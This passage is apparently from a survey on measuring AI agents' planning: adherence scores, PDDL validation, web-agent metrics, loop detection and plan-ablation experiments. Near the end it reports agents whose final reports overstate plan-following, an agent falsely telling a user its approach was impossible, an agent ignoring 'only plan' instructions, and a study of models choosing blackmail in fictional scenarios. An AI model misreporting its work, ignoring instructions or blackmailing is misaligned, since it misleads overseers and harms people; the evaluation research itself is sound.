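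The kappa of 0.99 in Liu and colleagues' study measures agreement on what kind of action the agent had taken, which is much easier to judge than how well the agent had followed its plan. It shows that the labels are reliable, but not that people who read the runs and judged plan-following for themselves would agree with the resulting PC scores.

Clearer rules would probably help scorers agree. Before scoring, the evaluator should decide whether a failed attempt counts as doing a step, whether one action can satisfy two steps, and whether an instruction such as "look around" needs an action of its own. Two people should then score the same sample of runs step by step, since a single verdict on each run would hide which kinds of step cause disagreement. If agreement stays low, the rules need more work before a program can apply them.

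LLM judges can handle looser wording. On the test data in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, the plan-adherence judge had a correlation of 0.917 with human scores, a recall of 0.892 on 65 errors, and an alpha of 0.827 across repeated runs. Its precision was 0.523, so nearly half of its flags didn't match an adherence error that the experts had marked. These figures are better than those for the paper's plan-quality judge. One person gave the human scores and another verified them, so the high correlation doesn't show that two people working independently would agree.

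### Drift and sensible revision

An adherence score doesn't distinguish between an agent that left its plan because it lost track of the task and one that left because it learned the plan was wrong. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second question to separate the two cases.

In their benchmark, released in November 2026, coding agents must build 3D browser games from an empty folder. A run takes hours and around a thousand model calls, and the harness shortens the agent's history several times, so the agent has many chances to forget the original task. The researchers divided each run into quarters, sampled operations from each quarter and had an LLM reviewer judge them. The reviewer decided whether each operation followed the plan the agent had made before it started coding (plan adherence) and whether it still served the task, including any changes approved during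 the run (goal retention).

The results for the largest tasks, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Plan adherence | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| | Goal retention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Plan adherence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Goal retention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | Plan adherence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |
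| | Goal retention | 84.5 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 96.2 |

By the end of these runs, about one in twelve of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled operations was outside its original plan, but all of them still served the goal. Those outside the plan were mostly work on features approved after the agent had written it. Bai and colleagues reasonably call this adaptation. If they had measured only plan adherence, the agent would have appeared to be gradually drifting from its goal.

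Kimi K3's low goal retention at the start is also less alarming than it looks, because most of its violations were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. Excluding these violations raises its goal retention over full runs from 96.1% to 99.3%. An evaluator who cares about obedience as well as progress should score such instructions separately, because an agent that ignores "only plan for now" could cause trouble even while working toward the right goal.

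However, keeping the same goal isn't enough to justify a departure from the plan. In the disorderly calendar repair described earlier, the agent's first edit served the goal, but the agent had learned nothing that gave it a reason to leave its plan.

An evaluator should count a departure from the plan as a revision only if the log contains a later event that undermined the plan, such as a test result, an error or a new request from the user, and the new action still serves the goal. Without such an event, a departure that serves the goal is a lapse in following the plan, and one that doesn't is drift. Some cases will remain unclear, and it is better to count them separately.

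When an agent rewrites its plan, scoring its adherence to both the original and the revised plan is more useful than giving a single score. Suppose the calendar agent plans to find the date-reading code, test it, repair it and retest it. The test shows that this code works, so the agent replaces the last two steps with finding the code that draws the calendar page, reproducing the crash there, repairing that code and retesting it. If it completes all the new steps, it scores 50% on the original plan (two of four steps) and 100% on the revised plan (six of six). Here the 50% reflects how much the plan changed, and the 100% shows that the agent followed the revised version.

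Oota and colleagues take the second approach with their LLM judge, instructing it to score later actions against the revised plan and not to penalize valid changes. But their structure-checking program compares the run with the steps the agent originally declared, so it could fail an agent that chose sequential mode and updated its plan as that mode requires.

An agent can rewrite its to-do list to fit what it has already done. The evaluator should therefore count an action as following a revised plan only if the revision came before the action, and should report how many times the agent changed its plan.

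### Choosing a method

Phase scoring is the best choice when many tasks share the same broad routine and a program can easily tell the phases apart. It takes little enough compute to use on thousands of runs, and it always gives the same run the same score. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could work outside programming, for example with a research agent that should go from observation to hypothesis to experiment. Someone has to define the phases and the rules for recognizing them, and should mark useful extras, such as running existing tests, as optional so that they don't lower the score.

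Step scoring suits plans that name specific actions and objects, especially when the environment has a limited set of commands. It is also the safest way to check for a step the agent must not skip. For example, if the agent has to correct a customer list before emailing everyone on it, a step score can show whether it corrected the right list first, whereas a phase score might record only that it edited a file and sent some messages.

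A judge is usually necessary for plans with steps such as "work out why the totals differ", because no single command corresponds to the step. Judges are also the most practical way to decide whether a revision to the plan was reasonable. However, they cost more, their verdicts vary between runs, and they can mistake an agent's claim to have done something for the action itself. The judge should have to cite the action or tool result that completed each step, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

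A program can match the steps it recognizes and pass the rest to a judge, along with the part of the trajectory where the mismatch occurred. People can then focus on cases where the two disagree or where a missed step could do real harm.

All three methods should penalize wrong order only where one step depends on another. The evaluator can mark those pairs of steps, as in Tewari's version of a plan, and score the share that the agent did in the right order. If the agent did two of three such pairs in the right order, it would score 2/3 for order, however it arranged the remaining steps.

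## Measuring planning from actions alone

An agent may write no plan, or write one and ignore it, but it always leaves a record of its actions. An evaluator can score that record without trusting any of the agent's text. If someone has written down the rules of the environment, a program can check every action exactly. Otherwise the evaluator has to compare the run with a human's, or look for signs of wasted effort such as loops.

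### Checking every step against formal rules

Researchers usually write the rules of a classical planning task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the state. A program called a validator begins at the starting state and checks the first action's preconditions. If they hold, it applies the effects and goes on to the next action. At the end it checks whether the goal is true.

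One of the tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used in their October 2026 study involves two servers, A and B, which can each handle up to three batches of web traffic. Server A is handling batch 1, server B is handling batch 2, and batch 3 is waiting. The goal is to have all three batches on A and to switch B off. The shortest plan has four actions:

| Action | Main precondition | Load on A afterward | Load on B afterward |
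|---|---|---|---|
| Remove batch 2 from B | Batch 2 is on B | 1 | 0 |
| Assign batch 2 to A | Batch 2 is unassigned and A has room | 2 | 0 |
| Assign batch 3 to A | Batch 3 is unassigned and A has room | 3 | 0 |
| Switch off B | B has no load | 3 | Off |

If the agent takes the same four actions but tries to switch off B first, the validator rejects the plan at its first step because B still has a load of 1, which makes the precondition false. A judge who skimmed the list might miss this error, since every action on it is necessary.

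The four actions can come in 24 orders. Eight are valid, because the only requirement is that the agent removes batch 2 from B before it reassigns the batch or switches B off. The validator accepts any of the eight.

### Four measures from validated actions

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues report executability as the share of runs that contain no impossible action. This measure doesn't require the agent to reach the goal, so an agent that does very little can score well.

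The length ratio applies to runs that succeed. It is L*/|π|, where L* is the length of the shortest valid plan and |π| is the number of actions the agent took. If the agent also stopped and restarted a service for no reason, it would take six actions instead of four and score 4/6, or 0.67.

The inspection rate is the share of actions that the agent took after checking the current state. Each check counts only toward the next action. In a published run of the server task, GPT-4o checked the state once and then took all four actions, so its inspection rate was 25%.

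Detection is the share of impossible tasks that the agent declares impossible. An agent could score 100% by declaring every task impossible, so evaluators also need to count false abstentions, where the agent gives up on a task it could have solved.

### The October 2026 study

The study has 50 tasks in five domains: stacking blocks, moving balls with a two-handed robot, delivering packages, managing servers and assigning hospital beds. Each domain has eight solvable tasks, whose shortest plans range from 2 to 63 actions, and two impossible ones. In one impossible delivery task, the destination city has no truck. The models read a description of each task in ordinary prose and never saw the underlying PDDL.

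In the offline version, the model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online version, it worked as an agent, with seven tools for inspecting the task, one for acting and one for declaring that it had finished. An impossible action ended the run, but a call that named a nonexistent object only returned an error.

The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model once on every task with each of six prompting strategies offline and three agent architectures online, for a total of 1,800 episodes. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each combination solved.

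| Method | What it involves | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | | | | | |
| Direct | Answer at once | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain of thought | Reason in text first | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Sketch subgoals first | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back | List the constraints first | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine | Criticize and revise a draft | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
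| Tree of Thoughts | Search over partial plans | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| **Online** | | | | | |
| ReAct | Alternate reasoning and tool calls | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion | Add written lessons from errors | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic | Review each action before taking it | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

The best offline combination solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks (31 of 40), and the best online one 40% (16 of 40). The choice of model mattered more than the method. None of the differences from direct prompting or ReAct was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 40 tasks the study could only have confirmed gaps of more than 20 percentage points.

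Impossible actions caused most of the failures. They appeared in 89% of the failed offline plans and ended 84% of the failed online runs. But some plans with no impossible actions still missed the goal. When Flash-Lite answered directly, 45% of its plans were executable and only 25% reached the goal.

The online agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs in which they acted, they never checked it, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Nothing in these tasks happens by chance, so an agent that understood the rules perfectly could work out each new state without checking. These agents evidently couldn't, because they kept attempting actions that a check would have shown to be impossible.

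The models nearly always acted as if a plan existed. They recognized an impossible task in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 came from a single task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. No combination recognized more than four of the ten impossible tasks. There was only one false abstention in 1,440 episodes.

### Why acting should be no harder than planning

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online in their environment doesn't have to be harder than writing a plan offline, so online scores don't have to be lower. An online agent could use its tools to collect the full task description, have any offline planning model write the whole plan, then carry out that plan one action at a time and declare that it has finished. It would succeed whenever the model's offline plan was valid.

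The argument needs three conditions. First, the agent must be able to learn everything in the description before it acts, which takes four tool calls in the server task. Second, its budget must cover those calls, every action in the plan and the final declaration. The server task needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 calls, and the budget was 20. Third, each action must have the same effect online as in the offline check. Chance events, or other people changing the environment, would break this condition.

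The environment therefore doesn't explain the gap between 77.5% and 40%. However, the proof shows only that some agent could match the offline score, and ReAct may still make that harder for a model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. An evaluator could test this by having the same agents write out the full plan before their first action.

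The argument doesn't apply to most websites, where an agent can't see the next page until it clicks. On those sites, a gap between offline and online scores could come from missing information as well as from poor planning.

### How far newer models have moved

The four models are well behind the current frontier, and the researchers deliberately chose models without built-in reasoning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models 360 freshly generated planning tasks and checked the answers with a validator. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three specialized planning programs solved 234. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of tasks from *PlanBench* (2022), an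 older and easier benchmark.

The 77.5% therefore doesn't show what current models can do offline. The online results are harder to update because Corrêa and colleagues gave the models the formal rules and asked for a finished plan. Their results don't show whether newer agents check the state before acting or recognize an impossible goal.

### Giving partial scores to invalid plans

A validator only passes or fails a plan, so it treats a plan with one mistake the same as a nonsensical one. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) propose several graded scores instead in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*. They first released the paper in August 2025 and have since added models they ran between June and September 2026.

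The simplest score is the share of the plan's actions that come before the first impossible one. Suppose the agent in the server task removes batch 2 from B, assigns batch 3 to B, tries to switch B off and then assigns batch 2 to A. The third action is impossible because B has a load again, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Calculating this score requires the task's rules but not a reference solution.

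Other scores compare the plan with a reference. The researchers consider a single reference too strict, so they use a planning program to produce five of the shortest valid plans and choose the one most similar to the model's plan. Each action earns 1 if it matches the reference action in the same position, 0.5 if it matches one in a different position, 0.25 if it is the right kind of action with the wrong objects, 0.125 if only the objects are similar and 0 if nothing matches. Another score, steps to validity, counts how many actions someone would have to add, remove, change or move to turn the plan into the reference. This count is an upper limit on the changes needed to make the plan valid, because a shorter repair may exist.

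Even five references can be too few. The server task has eight equally short solutions, so an invalid plan that nearly matches one of the three not used as references could lose points for the order of its steps.

The combined score can also overrate a plan that doesn't work. In one example, block c sits on block a, block b is on the table, and the goal is to put b on c. Gemma 4 26B planned to pick up c from the table, put c on a, put b on c and put a on b. The plan fails at the first step because c isn't on the table, and two actions would have been enough. Its combined score is still 0.59, because the formula averages the 0.40 that the plan scores as written with the 0.77 it would score after a program shifts its steps and swaps the names of its blocks. The combined score may help a researcher studying how models generate plans, but someone deciding whether to let an agent act should look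 at the executable share, which is 0 for this plan.

Graded scores can separate models that have the same success rate. On satellite-scheduling tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a success rate of 39%. But 97% of GPT-6 Sol's plans were executable, compared with 74% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. GPT-6 Sol's plans also needed about 8 changes on average to match the reference, while Claude's needed 13.

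Across all models and domains, 58.3% of the invalid plans failed at the first action. Armony and colleagues included small open-weight models and posed most of their tasks in prose, which may explain why their results look so much weaker than those of Corrêa and colleagues. On the satellite tasks, the success rate was 57% when the prompt used PDDL and 10% when it used prose, with one worked example in each case. Armony and colleagues discarded about a third of the 16,000 attempts because the model gave no usable plan, so the averages cover only the remaining attempts.

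### Comparing web agents with people

Nobody has written formal rules for most websites, so evaluators often compare an agent's route with a person's. For *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) completed 794 of WebArena's 812 tasks themselves and recorded each step. They defined five metrics and applied them to two agents based on GPT-4o mini. One agent chose each action as it went, and the other wrote a full plan first and kept it in its prompt. A higher score is better on every metric, including repetitiveness.

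| Metric | Calculation for each task | Step by step | Full plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step success | Human steps the agent matched / all human steps | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Recovery | Returns to the human route / departures from it | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Repetitiveness | 1 − (actions identical to the previous one / all actions) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Element accuracy | Actions that matched the agent's stated intention / all actions | 0.82 | 0.89 |
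| Partial success | Required items in the final answer / all required items | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Suppose the task is to show all smartphones in an online shop, and the person clicked "Products", "Electronics" and the smartphone filter. An agent clicks "About us", "Products" and "Electronics", scrolls down, and then applies the filter. It has matched all three human steps. It left the human route twice and returned both times, so its recovery rate is also 1.

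Only step success, recovery and repetitiveness measure the order of actions. Element accuracy depends on what the agent wrote, and partial success measures the answer. An LLM judge decides whether two actions mean the same thing, so its errors can affect these scores.

Step success and recovery are measured against the person's route, as if it were the only right one. In another task, the user wants to know how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. To start the second leg, the person clicked a button that reversed the directions, which made Harvard the starting point. The planning agent planned to type "Harvard University" into the starting box instead, which works just as well but doesn't match the human step. The agent's plan also mistakenly left out the step of selecting the walking option. Step success counts both differences as missed steps.

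The agent would also lose points for taking a shortcut. If it typed "smartphones" into the shop's search box and got the full list at once, it would match none of the three human steps. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording several good routes, as Sahoo and colleagues did for coding tasks, but an agent that takes an unrecorded route will still lose points.

The comparison of the two agents also needs some caution because the reported success rates are inconsistent. Shahnovsky and Dror report overall rates of 38.41% and 36.29%, but neither agent succeeded on more than 13% of the tasks on any of the five kinds of site. The paper's observation that recovery rates are close to success rates therefore carries little weight.

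### Counting loops

Loop rates can be measured without formal rules or a human route. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) gives explicit thresholds for looping. In ALFWorld and a similar game of science experiments, an agent is looping if it repeats an action at least five times in a row, or if a single action makes up at least half of its steps. On a simulated shopping site, it is looping if it issues the same search three times.

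These rules assume only that repetition is wasteful. That is usually true in a household game, but an agent waiting for a long software build should keep checking whether it has finished. Short runs can also trigger the rules by accident, since each action in a run of two different actions makes up half the steps. Evaluators should set a minimum run length and exempt repetition that the task requires.

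A low loop rate is weak evidence of planning, because an agent that wanders through a website without clicking anything twice also has no loops.

### Exploration and exploitation errors

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) detect some of this wandering without choosing a correct route. Their agents move around a grid and discover each cell only when they reach it. Some cells contain tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. Exploration means looking for new cells, and exploitation means using what the agent already knows to complete a task.

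A task is ready when the agent knows where it is and has met its requirements. At each step, the program works out which kind of move makes sense:

| Situation | Sensible move |
|---|---|
| No task is ready | Explore |
| The final task is ready | Go to it |
| Other tasks are ready and no unexplored cells remain | Go to one of them |
| Other tasks are ready and unexplored cells remain | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a sensible destination nor brings the agent closer to one. Depending on the situation, it counts as an exploration error, an exploitation error or both.

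This rule has a loophole. An agent standing between two unexplored areas could pace back and forth forever, because every step brings it closer to one of them. The program therefore keeps a stale score, which it resets whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task:

S = c + e + n.

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path since the last reset, e counts crossings between the same two cells beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several sensible destinations, a move that increases S is an error. If the agent paces between two neighboring cells, its first two crossings don't increase S, so it can go somewhere and come back without an error. The third crossing raises S from 0 to 1 and counts as an error.

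Park and colleagues tested 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every task, but in the second half of their runs, Claude tended to head straight for the goal through known cells, while Gemini kept visiting new ones on the way. Neither habit is clearly better, and success rates alone would not show the difference.

On a logarithmic scale, exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success among the models, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. This is partly a result of the design, because an agent can't complete a task it never finds. The balance could be quite different in tasks where the agent can see everything from the start.

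The agents made fewer errors when the harness kept track of the map and the tasks for them. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the exploration error rate fell from 0.172 to 0.030, and success rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Some errors that looked like poor planning were apparently caused by poor record-keeping.

This method is more tolerant than comparison with a reference route, because the agent can explore in any order. But the evaluator must know at every step which places are unexplored and which tasks are ready. That is easy on a grid and much harder in a code repository, where reopening a file may be careless or may be the only way to check a detail. Each rate also depends on the situations the agent's earlier actions created, so Park and colleagues advise against using it alone to rank agents.

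### Orderly actions without planning

A validator can prove that a sequence of actions works, but it can't show how the model found it. Some long plans need little foresight. The robot tasks in the October study have solutions of up to 29 actions, yet they were among the easiest offline because the solutions repeat a simple pattern. In block-stacking tasks, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. This routine always works, so a model that has learned it can produce valid plans without looking for better ones.

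The length ratio can be used to detect such a habit when the routine is wasteful. If only the top block of a ten-block tower needs to be moved, the shortest plan has two actions. An agent that first takes the whole tower apart succeeds but gets a very low ratio. When the routine happens to be the shortest solution, the ratio is 1 and can't be used to detect the habit.

Another check is to change the names in a task, as Chen and colleagues did with code repositories. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, down from 245. Its reasoning showed that it still recognized four of the eight domains, including a puzzle about pushing boxes, from their structure. In the four it never identified, it solved 134 tasks, down from 141, so it was not just recalling solutions to puzzles it could name. It may still have been applying general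 routines.

Familiar names also affect agents' actions. Park and colleagues normally label their tasks with meaningless codes. When they used the steps of a pasta recipe instead, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. GPT-4.1 could presumably predict from the recipe what to look for next. Using such knowledge is sensible, but it makes orderly actions weaker evidence of planning. Tests of a model's internal activity, which researchers have tried in small grid mazes, are a more direct way to study how the model chooses its actions.

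## Testing whether the plan changes the actions

A plan may only describe what an agent would have done anyway. Suppose an agent writes that it will find the date code, reproduce the crash, patch the code and retest, and then does exactly that. Its adherence score is perfect, but it might have taken the same steps without writing them down. Devstral-small, for instance, usually went through those steps when Liu and colleagues ran it without a plan.

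An agent's own report is not enough to show whether its plan changed its actions. In the observational study *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps they had stated. In those cases, their final reports tended to make the work sound closer to the plan than it was.

To find out whether a plan affects an agent's actions, an evaluator has to change only the plan and see whether the actions change. The evaluator can remove the plan, swap its priorities, delete, add or reorder steps, or repeat the plan later in the run. Removing the plan can give a very different impression of an agent than swapping the plan's priorities.

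### Removing a plan and switching its priority

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tried both on 160 tasks: 96 from customer service for a simulated shop, 28 from a simulated airline, and 36 from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday work such as travel booking and email. At one point in each task, the agent could usefully look up either of two things, A or B, first. The order did not affect the underlying records.

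The researchers prepared pairs of plans that differed only in which lookup came first. In one pair, the A plan opened with "The investigation of ratings for the listed Paris hotels comes first", and the B plan had "prices" instead of "ratings". The remaining steps in both were to choose the highest-rated hotel under a price limit, find its address and add a calendar reminder to book it.

For each pair, the agent started five times from the same point: twice with the A plan, twice with the B plan and once with no plan. With two wordings per task and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, this made 3,200 short runs. Each run stopped at the first relevant lookup, or when something else, such as an error, ended it.

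Let p_A be the share of runs in which the agent looked up A first. Then

D_A = p_A(A plan) − p_A(B plan)

R_A = p_A(A plan) − p_A(no plan)

G_A = p_A(no plan) − p_A(B plan).

D_A is the switching effect, R_A is the removal effect, and G_A is the gap between the agent's default and its behavior under the opposite plan. Adding and subtracting p_A(no plan) in the definition of D_A gives

D_A = [p_A(A plan) − p_A(no plan)] + [p_A(no plan) − p_A(B plan)] = R_A + G_A.

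This is arithmetic, so it holds however the agent behaves. It explains how the removal effect can be tiny when the switching effect is large. If the agent already prefers A, the A plan can have little effect on its actions, and nearly all of D_A comes from G_A.

This happened with Luna on the retail tasks, where the model chose A in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. The removal effect was 5.99 points, the gap was 84.64 and the switching effect was 90.63. An evaluator who only removed the A plan might conclude that plans have little effect on Luna's choices, even though changing the plan's priority changed the choice in almost every run. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

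The removal effect also has a ceiling, because p_A can't exceed 100%. On the airline tasks, Luna chose A in 89.29% of runs without a plan, so the A plan could add at most 10.71 points. It added 9.82, which is close to that maximum.

The table gives each group's effects in percentage points. R_B is the removal effect for the B plan, measured by how often the agent chose B.

| Tasks and model | Switching effect (D_A) | Removing the A plan (R_A) | Removing the B plan (R_B) |
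|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 90.6 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
| Retail, GPT-5.4 mini | 76.8 | 5.7 | 76.3 |
| Airline, Luna | 99.1 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 92.9 | 24.1 | 92.0 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 67.4 | 18.8 | 48.6 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 68.8 | 20.8 | 57.6 |

So an evaluator testing the same model on the same retail tasks could measure an effect of 6 points or 91, depending on which plan they remove.

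Some examples don't follow these averages. In the hotel example, Luna looked up prices in all five runs, whichever plan it had. The two runs with the B plan would get full marks for adherence, although the plan hadn't changed Luna's actions.

Runs that end in neither A nor B matter too. On the airline tasks without a plan, GPT-5.4 mini chose A in 71.43% of runs, never chose B, and did something else in the other 28.57%. With the A plan, it chose A in 95.54% of runs and again never chose B. If an evaluator dropped the other outcomes, A would account for 100% of choices in both conditions, and the removal effect would shrink from 24.11 points to zero.

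### What a removal test depends on

In the list-reversal test mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues changed the default but kept the plan the same. They used 20 retail and 20 airline tasks, with A at the top of a list of orders or reservations and B at the bottom. They ran each task with the list in both orders, three times per condition, and added a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Without a plan, reversing the list cut the share of runs that chose A by 63.3 to 98.3 points, depending on the model and the type of task. The switching effect was 100 points in both orders for five of the six groups and 96.7 in both for the sixth. But the effect of removing a plan depends partly on how the task presents its options. For Luna on the retail tasks, reversing the list raised the effect of removing the A plan from 3.3 points to 100 and lowered the effect of removing the B plan from 100 to zero.

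Removing a plan also removes the text around its priority sentence, which can itself affect the agent's choice. Li and colleagues replaced the priority sentence with a neutral reminder and kept the rest of the plan. GPT-5.4 mini then chose A on the airline tasks 26.7 points more often than with no plan, although nothing in the text favored A. The priority sentence alone had a switching effect of 86.7 to 100 points on the retail and airline tasks. The experiments therefore show that agents respond to a stated priority, but not that they need a plan with several steps.

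When a change removes several things at once, their effects can cancel out. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) shows this for agents that query databases. Removing a tool takes away both its function and the information it displays, and in some cases these losses had large, opposite effects that left no significant overall change. The same could happen with a plan whose priority helps the agent choose a particular action while its other instructions distract the agent. If removing a plan doesn't change the agent's actions, that is therefore only weak evidence that the plan had no effect.

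### Plans the agent writes itself

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the plans through the channel that developers use for instructions, and the plans stayed in view throughout. Models are trained to obey such instructions, so a large switching effect may reflect obedience more than planning. Each choice was also between two lookups that could be done in either order. The results may not carry over to a plan the agent writes itself, or to a choice where one route is clearly worse.

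A switching test is harder to run on text the agent wrote itself, because the agent normally writes only one version. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) used an agent that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. To get two versions, they made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning.

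Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used the reasoning it had written for the locked version, but it moved the file in 43 of them when given its reasoning for the unlocked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same affected the outcome in at most two pairs. Editing only the reasoning's statements about the lock changed the outcome in one pair, so the model seems to have followed its conclusions about what to do rather than the fact they were based on.

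Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in this test, but swapping its reasoning made little difference when the lock had changed since the start of the run. The result is also limited because both models are small and reasoning about one command is much simpler than planning a whole task.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar effect in a grid maze. They gave gpt-oss-20b part of the reasoning it had written for a different decision, then forced it to choose a move immediately. On average, the model gave the move that went with that reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and the move it had originally made 13–17%.

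They also added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the choice when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. An evaluator who alters a plan late, when the agent has nearly settled on an action, should therefore expect a smaller effect.

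Handwritten changes can also mislead. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect on the final decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Okcu and colleagues' inserted sentences probably worked better because the model had to answer immediately and could not reason its way back to its original answer.

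Deleting a self-written plan is difficult for a related reason. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence in which the model formed its plan, the same idea often returned later in the reasoning. They could measure its effect only after regenerating the text until the idea stopped returning. Mehta and Datta point out that an agent's later messages can also repeat parts of its plan, so deleting the original can leave copies behind. If the actions don't change after a deletion, the evaluator should check whether the plan was gone.

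### Changing the steps of a standard plan

Liu and colleagues altered a longer plan, SWE-agent's four-phase repair routine. The table summarizes how three of their four models responded.

| Change | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Mostly kept the four phases in order | Kept most phases but often skipped reproduction | Mostly read the code, then patched it |
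| Reproduction removed | Still reproduced bugs in some runs | Still reproduced bugs in some runs | Almost never reproduced bugs |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Still reproduced the bug first | Usually did about three of the four phases | Often patched right after reading |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Ran them after reading the code and again after validation | Ran them at the start and end | Often left out planned phases |

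The first row is needed to interpret the others. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip reproduction even when it had no plan, so its apparent compliance with plans that omit or postpone reproduction is little evidence that it followed them. Likewise, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran the repository's existing tests under the standard plan, so they would probably have run some of them whether or not the plan included that step.

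Devstral-small overrode the new order. On the order measure described earlier, a run that does all four phases in the old order scores 0.75 against the reordered plan. Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the others, about what it would have scored by ignoring the change every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents override an order that doesn't suit the way they solve problems. That may be sensible here, since a test written before the patch can confirm the bug.

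Other results show that the plan did influence the agents. DeepSeek-V3 covered 78% of the phases with the standard plan. Its usual routine without a plan was to read and patch, which would cover only 50%. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan. If they had been acting purely from habit, they should have reproduced bugs equally consistently in both conditions.

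An altered plan can also change behavior by disrupting the agent. When the plan omitted the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in 349 of roughly 500 runs, which led to repeated errors and often ended the run. It did the same in 413 runs when the plan added a summary at the end. These runs differ greatly from runs with the standard plan, so an evaluator who compared only how often each phase occurred could mistake these failures for evidence that the agent followed the new plan.

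Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's overall compliance slightly, from about 0.82 to about 0.84. Liu and colleagues describe the other models' results as similar to before, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on the bugs it failed to fix, compared with 0.74 across all bugs under the standard plan.

### Recovering a plan after the history is shortened

When a harness shortens an agent's history, which developers call compaction, the plan may disappear. This amounts to an accidental removal test. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki studied one such case in November 2026.

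The agent, Qwen3.8-27B in a coding harness called Pi, was trying to find out why text copied from the screen contained stray line breaks and spaces. In its reasoning, it decided to intercept Pi's own copy function, but its context was compacted before it had written any code for this. Afterward, it built a workaround and told the user that its original approach was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and changed only how the harness shortened the history. They counted how often the agent went on to build what it had decided on:

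| Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the approach |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Agent's visible messages kept word for word, with a tool for searching the full history | 24 of 35 |
| The same, without the text explaining what was missing | 20 of 35 |
| The same, but the tool could not retrieve old reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| Short digest made by a program | 12 of 35 |

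Woolford designed the method in the second row, but the researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the AI scorers didn't know which method each run had used. The full method did better than the summary and the digest, and the version without access to old reasoning did better than those two combined. These differences were statistically significant. Removing the explanatory text made no significant difference, although with 35 runs the test could have detected only a large drop.

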